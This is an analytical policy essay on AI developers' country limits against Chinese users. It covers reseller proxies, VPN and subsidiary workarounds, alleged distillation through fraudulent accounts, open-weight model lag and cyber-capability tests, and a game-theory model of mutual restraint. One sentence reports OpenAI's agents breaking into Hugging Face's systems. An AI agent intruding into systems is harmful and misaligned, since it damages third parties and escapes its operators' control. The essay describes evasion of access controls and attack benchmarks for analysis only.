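*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a trade in Claude tokens that serves students, professors, hobbyists and companies. Qian is a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab.

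The proxy market has several layers. Suppliers obtain accounts and the credentials needed to keep them open. Transfer station operators run their services on those accounts and charge in yuan. Their customers include programmers, firms, app makers and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic closes one supplier's accounts, an operator can buy from another. Qian thinks a new proxy can be running within hours.

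Operators usually charged about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens (the units of text by which providers bill), 70 to 90 percent below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they pool discounted and unused capacity, and partly because some swap in cheaper models. They may also make money from customers' data, since every request and answer passes through their servers, and records of a good model solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models.

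Qian marks this last claim as unverified. Chinese developers told her or wrote publicly that operators sell such records, but she could not establish whether they do it systematically or who buys them. Later she writes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which is more than she has shown. Her main evidence is that collections of Claude's answers circulate online with no stated origin, and they could have come from elsewhere. She also says it is difficult to verify what share of accounts fraudsters open with stolen credit cards.

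Some of her account rests on informal conversations. She also says that the CISPA researchers audited 17 proxies and found widespread model swapping, citing the MedQA result as an example. They tested three proxies, and the model behind the MedQA result passed its fingerprint test.

Other reports broadly support this account. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found buyers seeking low prices, a way around regional limits, or data for distillation. Some buyers may therefore be eligible for direct access and simply want a lower price. Lenhard relied mainly on a single Chinese forum thread. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.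 These accounts are strong evidence that the market exists, but they don't establish how many people use it.

### Ant and ByteDance

Large companies have other ways to get access. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported how staff at Ant and ByteDance were using Claude despite the ownership rule.

OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through a company network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance instead began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions in 2026, and they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers, including Microsoft's Azure, according to Free Press Journal, which adds that none of this reportedly broke US or Chinese law. It did break Anthropic's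 terms, whereas OpenAI and Google willingly sold access to Singapore subsidiaries.

The evidence is decent for ByteDance, where five employees described the expenses scheme. The evidence for Ant comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither account gives the number of users, so the scale of the practice is unknown. Anthropic restated its ban in its reply and did not dispute the report.

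ByteDance's scheme is a strange outcome for a country limit, because the company was excluded but still paid Anthropic's price for Anthropic's product by reimbursing expense claims.

Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. The ban followed reports that the tool contained hidden code for flagging users in China. A company has little reason to ban a tool that nobody there uses, so Alibaba's staff had probably been using it.

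### Alleged distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes the largest claims about leakage. It accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models.

Anthropic made a bigger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

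| Accused developer | Exchanges alleged | What the requests targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks, autonomous problem-solving |

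MiniMax accounts for most of the February total in the table, while DeepSeek, the best-known company listed, accounts for about 1 percent. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, an excluded developer got the latest Claude about as quickly as paying customers in permitted countries.

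Anthropic's post also mentions a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, a number often cited in discussions of the February campaigns. That network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so its size is a poor measure of any one laboratory's activity. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo about distillation in April, both mistook the proxies for a service built for a few laboratories. In her view, the laboratories are customers in a much larger market.

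The Alibaba figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or roughly 26 per account. A programmer using an AI assistant could easily send 26 a day. The campaign would stand out only to someone who could see that thousands of accounts were acting together.

#### How far to believe the allegations

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs. The company said in February that it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using technical records and in some cases confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors. It also said that, unlike normal use, the requests were repetitive and concentrated on a few skills. That distinction matters for Alibaba because its engineers might also have been using Claude for ordinary programming through the same kind of accounts.

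The company's letter to the senators also asked Congress to close loopholes in chip controls, penalise Chinese laboratories for distillation and make it easier for US laboratories to share information about threats, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). The company therefore had a reason to report the largest number it could defend.

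OpenAI, a competitor, provides some support. It told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal on national security law. OpenAI also suspended Alibaba-linked users in June on a similar suspicion. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, but they reached their conclusions from separate systems.

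DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the June letter. Their silence isn't an admission, and Alibaba in particular may have had legal reasons to say little, because on 23 June, the day before the letter became public, it had sued over its Pentagon listing.

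Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, disputed the allegations in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. He said the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common but objects to fraudulent accounts and copying without permission, which Tian's general point doesn't address.

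Even if every number is right, the count of exchanges does not measure how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models, but its post does not measure this.

### Does partial denial still count?

Supporters of country limits can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the limits are useful if they make it slower and riskier for excluded users to get access. Research on digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues suggests that bans may make copying difficult enough to deter casual users, even though they don't eliminate it.

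A student in Beijing could buy Claude through a resale service for a fraction of what a student in Boston paid, even though restrictions normally make a product more expensive. But the student in Beijing may get a weaker model without knowing it, the service's operator can read everything the student sends, and the service may shut down while the student still needs it.

These problems mostly affect people who pose little security risk. Ant's employees had corporate accounts and ByteDance's engineers had genuine subscriptions, so both groups had less reason to worry about counterfeit models. The companies that an ownership rule is mainly meant to exclude also have the most money and foreign offices to help them get around it.

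A better argument for the limit is that it restricts the scale of use. ByteDance buys OpenAI's models openly and in bulk through Microsoft, but for Claude it was reimbursing individual subscriptions. Those may be enough to help its programmers write code, but no sensible company would build a product for millions of people on accounts that Anthropic could close at any time. Smaller app makers do build on proxies, according to Qian, and they take that risk. The limit therefore probably keeps large companies from the most valuable commercial use of the model.

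Country limits have been less effective against distillation, if Anthropic's figures are roughly right. A laboratory that wants training data needs many answers but doesn't need a long-term supplier. It must check that a proxy is delivering the real model, or it may waste money copying a cheaper substitute. An official account would have been simpler and might have yielded far more data, but nobody outside these companies can estimate the difference.

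Partial denial is least useful when someone needs only a few answers. A criminal planning one cyberattack could get them through a single proxy in an afternoon. The provider would then see the proxy's account instead of the criminal's, which Qian considers a flaw in any safety system that relies on tracing and suspending users. In such a case, a country limit could make things worse by moving someone from an account the provider can watch to one whose real user it can't identify.

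## How long before a comparable model is available elsewhere?

An excluded user can also wait for a comparable model that anyone can download. By mid-2026, the best downloadable models were roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured and how. Even if nobody evades a country limit, it therefore works only until a comparable downloadable model is released.

### Foreign availability

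Denying a product achieves little once buyers can get an equivalent from a foreign supplier. Export-control officials call this problem foreign availability. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, wrote in 1979 that when one country applies a control alone, a purchaser can simply shift to a comparable supplier in another.

*Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets four conditions for foreign availability. The item must be available in fact to the country in question, come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and exist in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. An item the country makes itself counts as available. For China, the quantity is large enough if it meets the country's military needs, so that US exports would add little to its military potential.

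If all four conditions are met, the Secretary of Commerce lifts the control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can still keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the supply. This would be odd if the supplier were China, because the United States would be negotiating with the country it was trying to restrict.

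The regulation doesn't apply to a company's own limits, but its conditions are still the right ones to check. Chinese open-weight models, such as those from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, easily meet the first two conditions. Disagreements about country limits are mostly about quality and quantity.

A rival product can exist but be too scarce or too poor to count as a comparable alternative. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined whether China, Russia and similar countries could get high-performance computers without American help. China had built two series, both based on US technology, but in small quantities and of lower quality than American machines. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in these countries. GAO concluded that such computers were not available there without restriction.

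Governments have also been slow to apply the test. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), the Commerce Department took an average of 16 months to complete assessments that were meant to take 90 days under the law. At that pace, an equivalent AI model would appear long before the assessment was finished.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January. It combines results from many benchmark tests into one score per model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap for that day was the time since that date.

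The estimate depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the samples. An open model that lost to an older closed model in 90 out of 100 samples would pass. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

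Epoch gives two reasons why even this figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It includes the caveat that some of the extra gap on private tests could come from outside hosts running the open models badly.

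The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber abilities. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering. They also attempted simulated attacks on corporate networks, including a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

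AISI's main estimate is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The current range describes GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it performed worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

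The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a broader set of tests, covering cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model seemed only two months behind. As an American agency, CAISI might like to find a large American lead, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and ran the model on its own servers.

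| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Almost 7 |

The most recent estimates are towards the upper end. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. These tests differ from those used for the May estimate, so the higher numbers don't mean that the gap has widened.

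### Why one number won't do

A lag on one kind of task is a poor guide to the lag on another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent on a public test of graduate-level science and Claude Mythos Preview scored 93, a difference within the margin of error. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. Losing access to the American model would therefore matter little to a student with chemistry questions but much more to a software company.

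Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more extreme case. When it came out in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published a week later, found that Kimi K3 did worse at hacking. On the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In 41 tests of exploiting browser flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what code the target runs, in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none.

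The lag also measures the time needed to match an older model, not the distance to the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months on another composite index, but Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

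### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January and withholds it from China. Reseller proxies begin to offer it there on 1 February, and a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally good open-weight model on 1 June.

Everyone in China goes without the model in January. From February to May, the limit excludes only people who can't or won't use a proxy. From June, it no longer deprives anyone of that level of ability. A user who evades the limit as soon as possible therefore loses one month, and a user who never evades it loses five. If half of would-be users evade it, the average loss is three months.

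| Time until an open equivalent | Loss for a user who never evades | Loss for a user who evades after one month | Average if half evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 1 month | 4.5 months |

A longer gap does not change the third column. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within a day, so it would have been delayed by only that day even if the gap had been two years.

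Better enforcement helps most when the gap is long. If the developer could delay evasion until 1 April, the average loss with a five-month gap would rise from three months to four. With a two-month gap, it would rise only from 1.5 months to two, because the open model would be available before the proxies were.

The example treats access as all or nothing. A company such as ByteDance that wanted to build a large product on the model would lose the full five months, whatever access its engineers could get individually.

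### What a few months are worth

The best argument that a short delay is useful comes from computer security, where four months is enough to fix a good deal of software. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Users also have to install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to publish a fix may therefore help attackers unless they also get it to users quickly. Like other arguments about cyber misuse, this one supports vetted access more than a country limit.

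A developer can also renew its lead by withholding another, better model. If it does this in April, its customers will have the new model by June, when the excluded firm gets an equivalent of the January one. The firm could stay five months behind for years. That matters a great deal to companies that compete with each other, but much less to somebody who needs a fixed level of ability, because a model that reaches that level keeps it however much American models improve. Kimi K3, for example, completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, which the two institutes took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once given a way in.

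Quantity is the hardest of the regulation's conditions to judge. Anyone can copy published weights for almost nothing, but each running copy needs expensive chips. This barely affects small users. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. But a company serving a hundred million people needs many chips. If US export controls keep these scarce in China, an open model as good as Claude could still fail to replace it at that scale, and much of the exclusion's effect would then be due to chip controls.

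Critics argue that refusing to sell shortens the time before a comparable model is available elsewhere, because it gives local developers customers who have no other supplier. But selling can shorten it too. In 1998 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Selling access to AI models raises the same worry, because developers can train their own models on the outputs, a technique called distillation.

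Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, after Anthropic adopted its ownership rule in September 2025. AISI's cyber lag shrank over roughly the same period. Too much else changed to isolate the effect of country limits from either figure.

### Have users switched to Chinese models?

There is little evidence that the US government's June 2026 orders drove users to Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI had already reported that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI, so any increase measured from June 2026 would partly reflect a trend that began before the orders.

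Price is an obvious explanation for switching to a Chinese model. A firm in Jakarta could switch for that reason alone, without considering US policy. On cyber tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a general text leaderboard and cost 40 percent less. Chinese models are not always cheaper, though. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

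Individual cases are hard to interpret. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company under attack might choose an open model because it can run the model privately, or because a closed model might refuse to handle attack code. Neither reason has much to do with price or fear of losing access.

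Customers who switch mainly to save money would behave differently from those who switch because they fear losing access. Customers who want to save money can send requests to DeepSeek's own servers. Customers who fear losing access gain little from that, because DeepSeek can close an account as easily as Anthropic can, and China's draft export rules of October 2026 might give it a reason to. They would download the weights and run them on hardware they control, even at a higher cost. This fear should also have been stronger among foreign customers than American ones, who saw the same prices but were not the target of the June order. A jump in self-hosting among foreign firms after June, with no similar jump in the United States, would be good evidence that the threat of exclusion was driving customers away.

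## What makes a company keep or abandon a limit?

A developer might refuse Chinese customers only as long as its competitors refuse them too. Economists study this kind of restraint with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

### A model of mutual restraint

Suppose a few developers all refuse to serve Northlake, the invented robotics firm, and others like it. They have no contract with each other. Each holds back because it expects the rest to, and each will start selling for good if it discovers that a rival has. Five numbers decide whether the limit survives:

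- C is what a company earns per period while everyone keeps the limit.
- D is what it earns per period while it sells secretly and the others hold back.
- P is what it earns per period once everyone sells.
- d, a number between 0 and 1, is today's value of a dollar that arrives one period from now.
- L is the number of periods before rivals notice secret selling.

Earnings here include indirect effects, such as the damage from a customer that copies the AI model. The payoff model assumes that D exceeds C, since otherwise no company would be tempted to abandon the limit, and that C exceeds P.

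A company that keeps the limit forever earns C now, C next period (worth dC today), and so on:

C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

A company that cheats earns D for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

D(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + d^L × P / (1 − d)

Keeping the limit pays at least as well if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives

C ≥ D − d^L × (D − P)

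which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The top of the fraction is the extra money a company makes each period by cheating. The bottom is what it loses each period once its rivals find out and start selling too. The left side shrinks as L grows, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the condition holds for every company, the limit lasts without outside enforcement.

If C = 10, D = 14, P = 6 and d = 0.9 per quarter, the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. The limit survives if rivals notice cheating within six quarters and fails if they need seven, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, which is above 0.5, and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48, which is below it.

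| Quarters before rivals notice | Value today of cheating | Value today of keeping the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 100 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 100 |
| 6 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 7 | 101.7 | 100 |
| 12 | 117.4 | 100 |

A company with d = 0.9 per quarter is quite impatient, because it values a dollar received a year from now at only 66 cents. With d = 0.97, the limit would survive even if cheating went unnoticed for 22 quarters. But AI developers may well be impatient. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress makes competition between developers more like a single round, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

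If P is 12 and the other numbers stay the same, each company does better when everyone sells (12) than when everyone refuses (10). A company that cheats and is caught after one quarter gets 122, compared with 100 for keeping the limit. The fraction is now 4/2, or 2, which d^L can't reach because it is never more than 1. No threat of retaliation can sustain the limit, because retaliation leaves the cheater better off than before it cheated. Such a limit has to depend on law, conviction or self-protection.

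### Which case resembles the AI market?

If we count only sales, the market looks like the second case. China has large customers, and several American developers could share them and all earn more than they do by staying away.

P falls below C only if the harm from general selling outweighs the new revenue. The most plausible such harm is copying. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that distillation could help competitors launch cheaper products, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Chinese models already compete for American customers. MEXC reports that Lindy, a San Francisco startup, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek and, by its founder's account, saved millions of dollars. If selling to Chinese laboratories made their models much better, American developers could lose more at home than they gained in China. But DeepSeek's low prices may have little to do with copying, and nobody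 has published a figure for the damage that would let us estimate P.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were all selling to Chinese-owned groups in 2026, but Anthropic kept its ownership rule. In the model, Anthropic should have started selling as soon as it learned of these sales. It tightened enforcement instead, so fear of setting off a general rush to sell can't be why it keeps the rule.

The refusal to sell directly in mainland China is harder to interpret, because OpenAI and Anthropic both keep to it and this could be a tacit bargain. But both companies give intellectual property theft and misuse as their reasons, which would apply whatever the other company did.

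The model also leaves out what a company earns if it keeps the limit while its rivals sell (E). Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, include E in their analysis of whether AI developers will cooperate on safety. They find that five things make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a higher C, a higher E, a lower D and a lower P. Once rivals are selling openly, trust and C no longer matter, and a company should keep its limit only if E is at least as large as P, which is what it would earn by selling too. For Anthropic, the question is therefore what would make refusing alone worth at least as much as selling.

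### How would rivals notice?

Economists have studied secret selling in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but are tempted to undercut each other. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that enforcing such an agreement mostly means detecting violations, because a price cut gains little once the other members know about it and match it.

He calculated how the chance of detection grows with the number of customers. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret deal, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one in a hundred, and is almost certain to hear about at least one in a thousand. Cartels therefore tend to hold against small buyers and fail against large ones. A country limit has the same weakness. At 1 percent per deal, a developer that secretly supplied only Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would face a 3 percent chance of discovery.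 The true chance is surely higher because reporters watch these companies closely, but a few contracts with large companies are still much easier to hide than a chatbot open to everyone in Shanghai.

In one respect, a country limit is harder to police than a cartel. Stigler thought the basic sign of cheating in a cartel was that a seller was getting business it would not otherwise get, which its rivals notice because they lose customers. But if every developer refuses Tencent and OpenAI then signs it, Anthropic's sales figures would not change, because Anthropic never had Tencent's business to lose.

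Rivals would have to rely on other signs, which are noisy. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 may blame 20 losses on bad luck, but would suspect a loaded die after 400 losses in 1,000. For AI developers, evasion is the equivalent of bad luck. If a rival's model is used in Shenzhen, the rival may have sold it there, or engineers there may have used a reseller proxy.

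*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can last even when its members can't tell cheating from weak demand. They see only the market price, not each other's output, and either cause can lower the price. They agree on a trigger price, and if the price drops below it, everyone competes for a fixed number of periods before returning to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the members know it, but they still have to carry out the punishment after a low price because cheating would otherwise become safe.

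Temporarily punishing suspected cheating would work badly for country limits. Green and Porter assume a stable industry in which firms sell identical products and can adjust only how much they produce, but AI developers keep changing what they sell. The effects of a temporary punishment would also be hard to reverse. A cartel can raise its prices again after a price war, but a developer that opened its model to Chinese laboratories for six months could not take back the answers they had collected. Developers therefore have good reason to ignore ambiguous evidence of cheating, and if they do, the threat of retaliation will deter much less of it.

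It is uncertain how quickly outsiders learn of sales. The press reported Microsoft's growth figures for China in the year to June 2025 in June 2026, about a year after that period ended. Microsoft wasn't cheating, but this suggests that such a lag is realistic even for a very large business. Better monitoring could shorten it.

### Could the companies simply agree?

An explicit agreement between companies would make cheating easier to define, and they could appoint an auditor to look for it. But the agreement might be illegal, because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, restricts agreements between competitors. Stigler called dividing up buyers an "obvious and easily detectible violation" of the act.

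A country limit is a little different from a cartel dividing a market, where each member gets customers to itself. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google jointly refused Alibaba, none of them would get Alibaba. The agreement would look more like a collective boycott, and its legality would depend on its purpose and its effect on competition. US antitrust law covers export trade only in some circumstances, so the companies might have a defence, but they'd be taking a serious risk. An excluded customer could point out that Anthropic's 2025 announcement listed competition from Chinese firms among its reasons.

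Askell and colleagues distinguish agreements that benefit firms but harm their customers, such as price fixing, from agreements that benefit people outside the market, such as a shared commitment to pollute less. This distinction could help the companies, but a shared country limit could fit either description, depending on how serious one considers the security risk and how much weight one gives to the excluded customers.

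Antitrust law targets agreements between companies, so each company can adopt its own limit, publish it, and read what its rivals publish. Legal trouble is more likely if the companies exchange customer lists, promise each other not to serve named firms, or threaten to start selling if a competitor does. Those same actions would make a mutual limit self-sustaining. A statute that applied to all the companies would avoid this legal risk, which is one reason a company with a strict limit might lobby for it.

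### What refusing costs

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Anthropic put the cost of its ownership rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The article gives no period for the figure. This was a substantial amount for the company in September 2025, as its revenue in the first half of that year was $1.2 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. At that pace, a cost of $200 million a year would equal about 8 percent of revenue.

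Comparing the same $200 million with Anthropic's current revenue understates what the rule costs now, because sales to Chinese-owned firms would have grown too. Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day, based on its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If sales to the excluded customers had grown at the same rate, the rule would now cost about $2.7 billion a year. This is a guess, but what ByteDance alone spends with Microsoft makes it plausible.

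The money at stake doesn't predict which companies refuse to sell. Microsoft earns so little of its revenue in China that it could have given up its AI sales there with little loss, but it kept selling. Anthropic, which was far smaller, gave up a larger share of its revenue.

Microsoft's position is closer to D in the model. According to MEXC, Judson Althoff, then its chief commercial officer, called Microsoft the only business that connected the AI centres of America's West Coast and China's East Coast. That position is valuable partly because other companies refuse to sell in China. If OpenAI and Anthropic both opened offices in Shanghai, Microsoft would have to share the market.

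### Protection from copying

A company that fears distillation has a reason to refuse Chinese laboratories whether or not its rivals do. This raises E less than one might expect, because a laboratory that Anthropic turns away can try to copy GPT instead. The refusal therefore protects Claude's advantages over GPT but does little for the overall American lead. Anthropic also reports that excluded laboratories copied Claude anyway.

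Anthropic banned copying well before it adopted an ownership rule. Its 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud forbade using Claude to train a competing model without approval. The ownership rule lets Anthropic turn away a Chinese-owned applicant without waiting for evidence of copying.

OpenAI and Google also fear that Chinese laboratories will copy their models, but neither has a rule excluding customers based on who owns them. Fear of copying is a good reason to restrict Chinese laboratories, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also excludes Chinese-owned companies that won't train models, such as a hotel chain.

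### Relations with Washington

A company may keep a limit to stay on good terms with the US government, or to avoid building a business that the government might later shut down. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic mentions possible restrictions on China-linked customers in its prospectus and warns that even a "perceived failure" to keep foreign state actors out could bring regulatory action. A company that expects restrictions on certain customers gives up less by refusing them now, since it might soon lose them anyway.

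Having the strictest voluntary rule did not protect Anthropic from government interference. The June 2026 order applied to the company and covered even its own foreign employees, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the government's attitude towards the company as a risk in itself. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected such intervention and that it would happen again. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of a similar order.

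Microsoft continued its China business after its president described it to US lawmakers. The US government may punish a company for losing control of a dangerous model, but it tolerated ordinary sales to ByteDance until mid-2026.

### Staff and public reputation

Companies also answer to their employees and to public opinion. Askell and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that developers seek only profit, but they think this is false and that other motives mostly push developers towards caution. They cite technology workers who have shown concern for the social effects of what they build.

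Of the possible drivers, staff pressure has the least evidence behind it. The Next Web's account of the Singapore sales describes alarm in Washington but no protest by staff at OpenAI or Google. Staff may also resist a limit that goes too far. The June order locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of models they worked on, whereas the company's ownership rule does not affect them.

Reputation probably matters more to Anthropic than to its competitors, because Anthropic has told the public that Chinese-controlled companies are a national security risk. If it dropped the rule, it would have to say either that the risk was gone or that it had decided to accept it. OpenAI could adopt or drop an ownership rule with less embarrassment, because it has said only that nationality by itself shouldn't decide access.

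### Investors

Shareholders might object when a company turns away billions of dollars, but at Anthropic they could do little about it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, alongside profit.

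Investors don't seem to mind such limits so far. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* reports that demand for Anthropic's shares was about six times the supply, although banks had turned down orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing US rules on the arms trade.

The pressure could increase if growth slows. As of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of these costs are fixed, while revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models. After two bad quarters, a company in that position could be strongly tempted to sell to Chinese customers. The founders' votes would protect the limit only if the founders still wanted it, since nothing in the voting structure stops them from dropping it.

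### Cloud partners

Cloud companies can make a limit pointless if they have separate rights to sell the model. If OpenAI adopted an ownership rule, it would lose its direct sales to Chinese-owned firms, but Microsoft could still sell those firms most of the GPT models' outputs through Azure. This may be part of the reason OpenAI has no such rule, though it has never said so.

Anthropic's limit is worth more because the company kept control over who could use Claude through its partners. Anthropic depends heavily on those partners. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, drawing on Reuters, reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. If either had insisted on selling Claude to Chinese groups, Anthropic would have been in a weak position to refuse.

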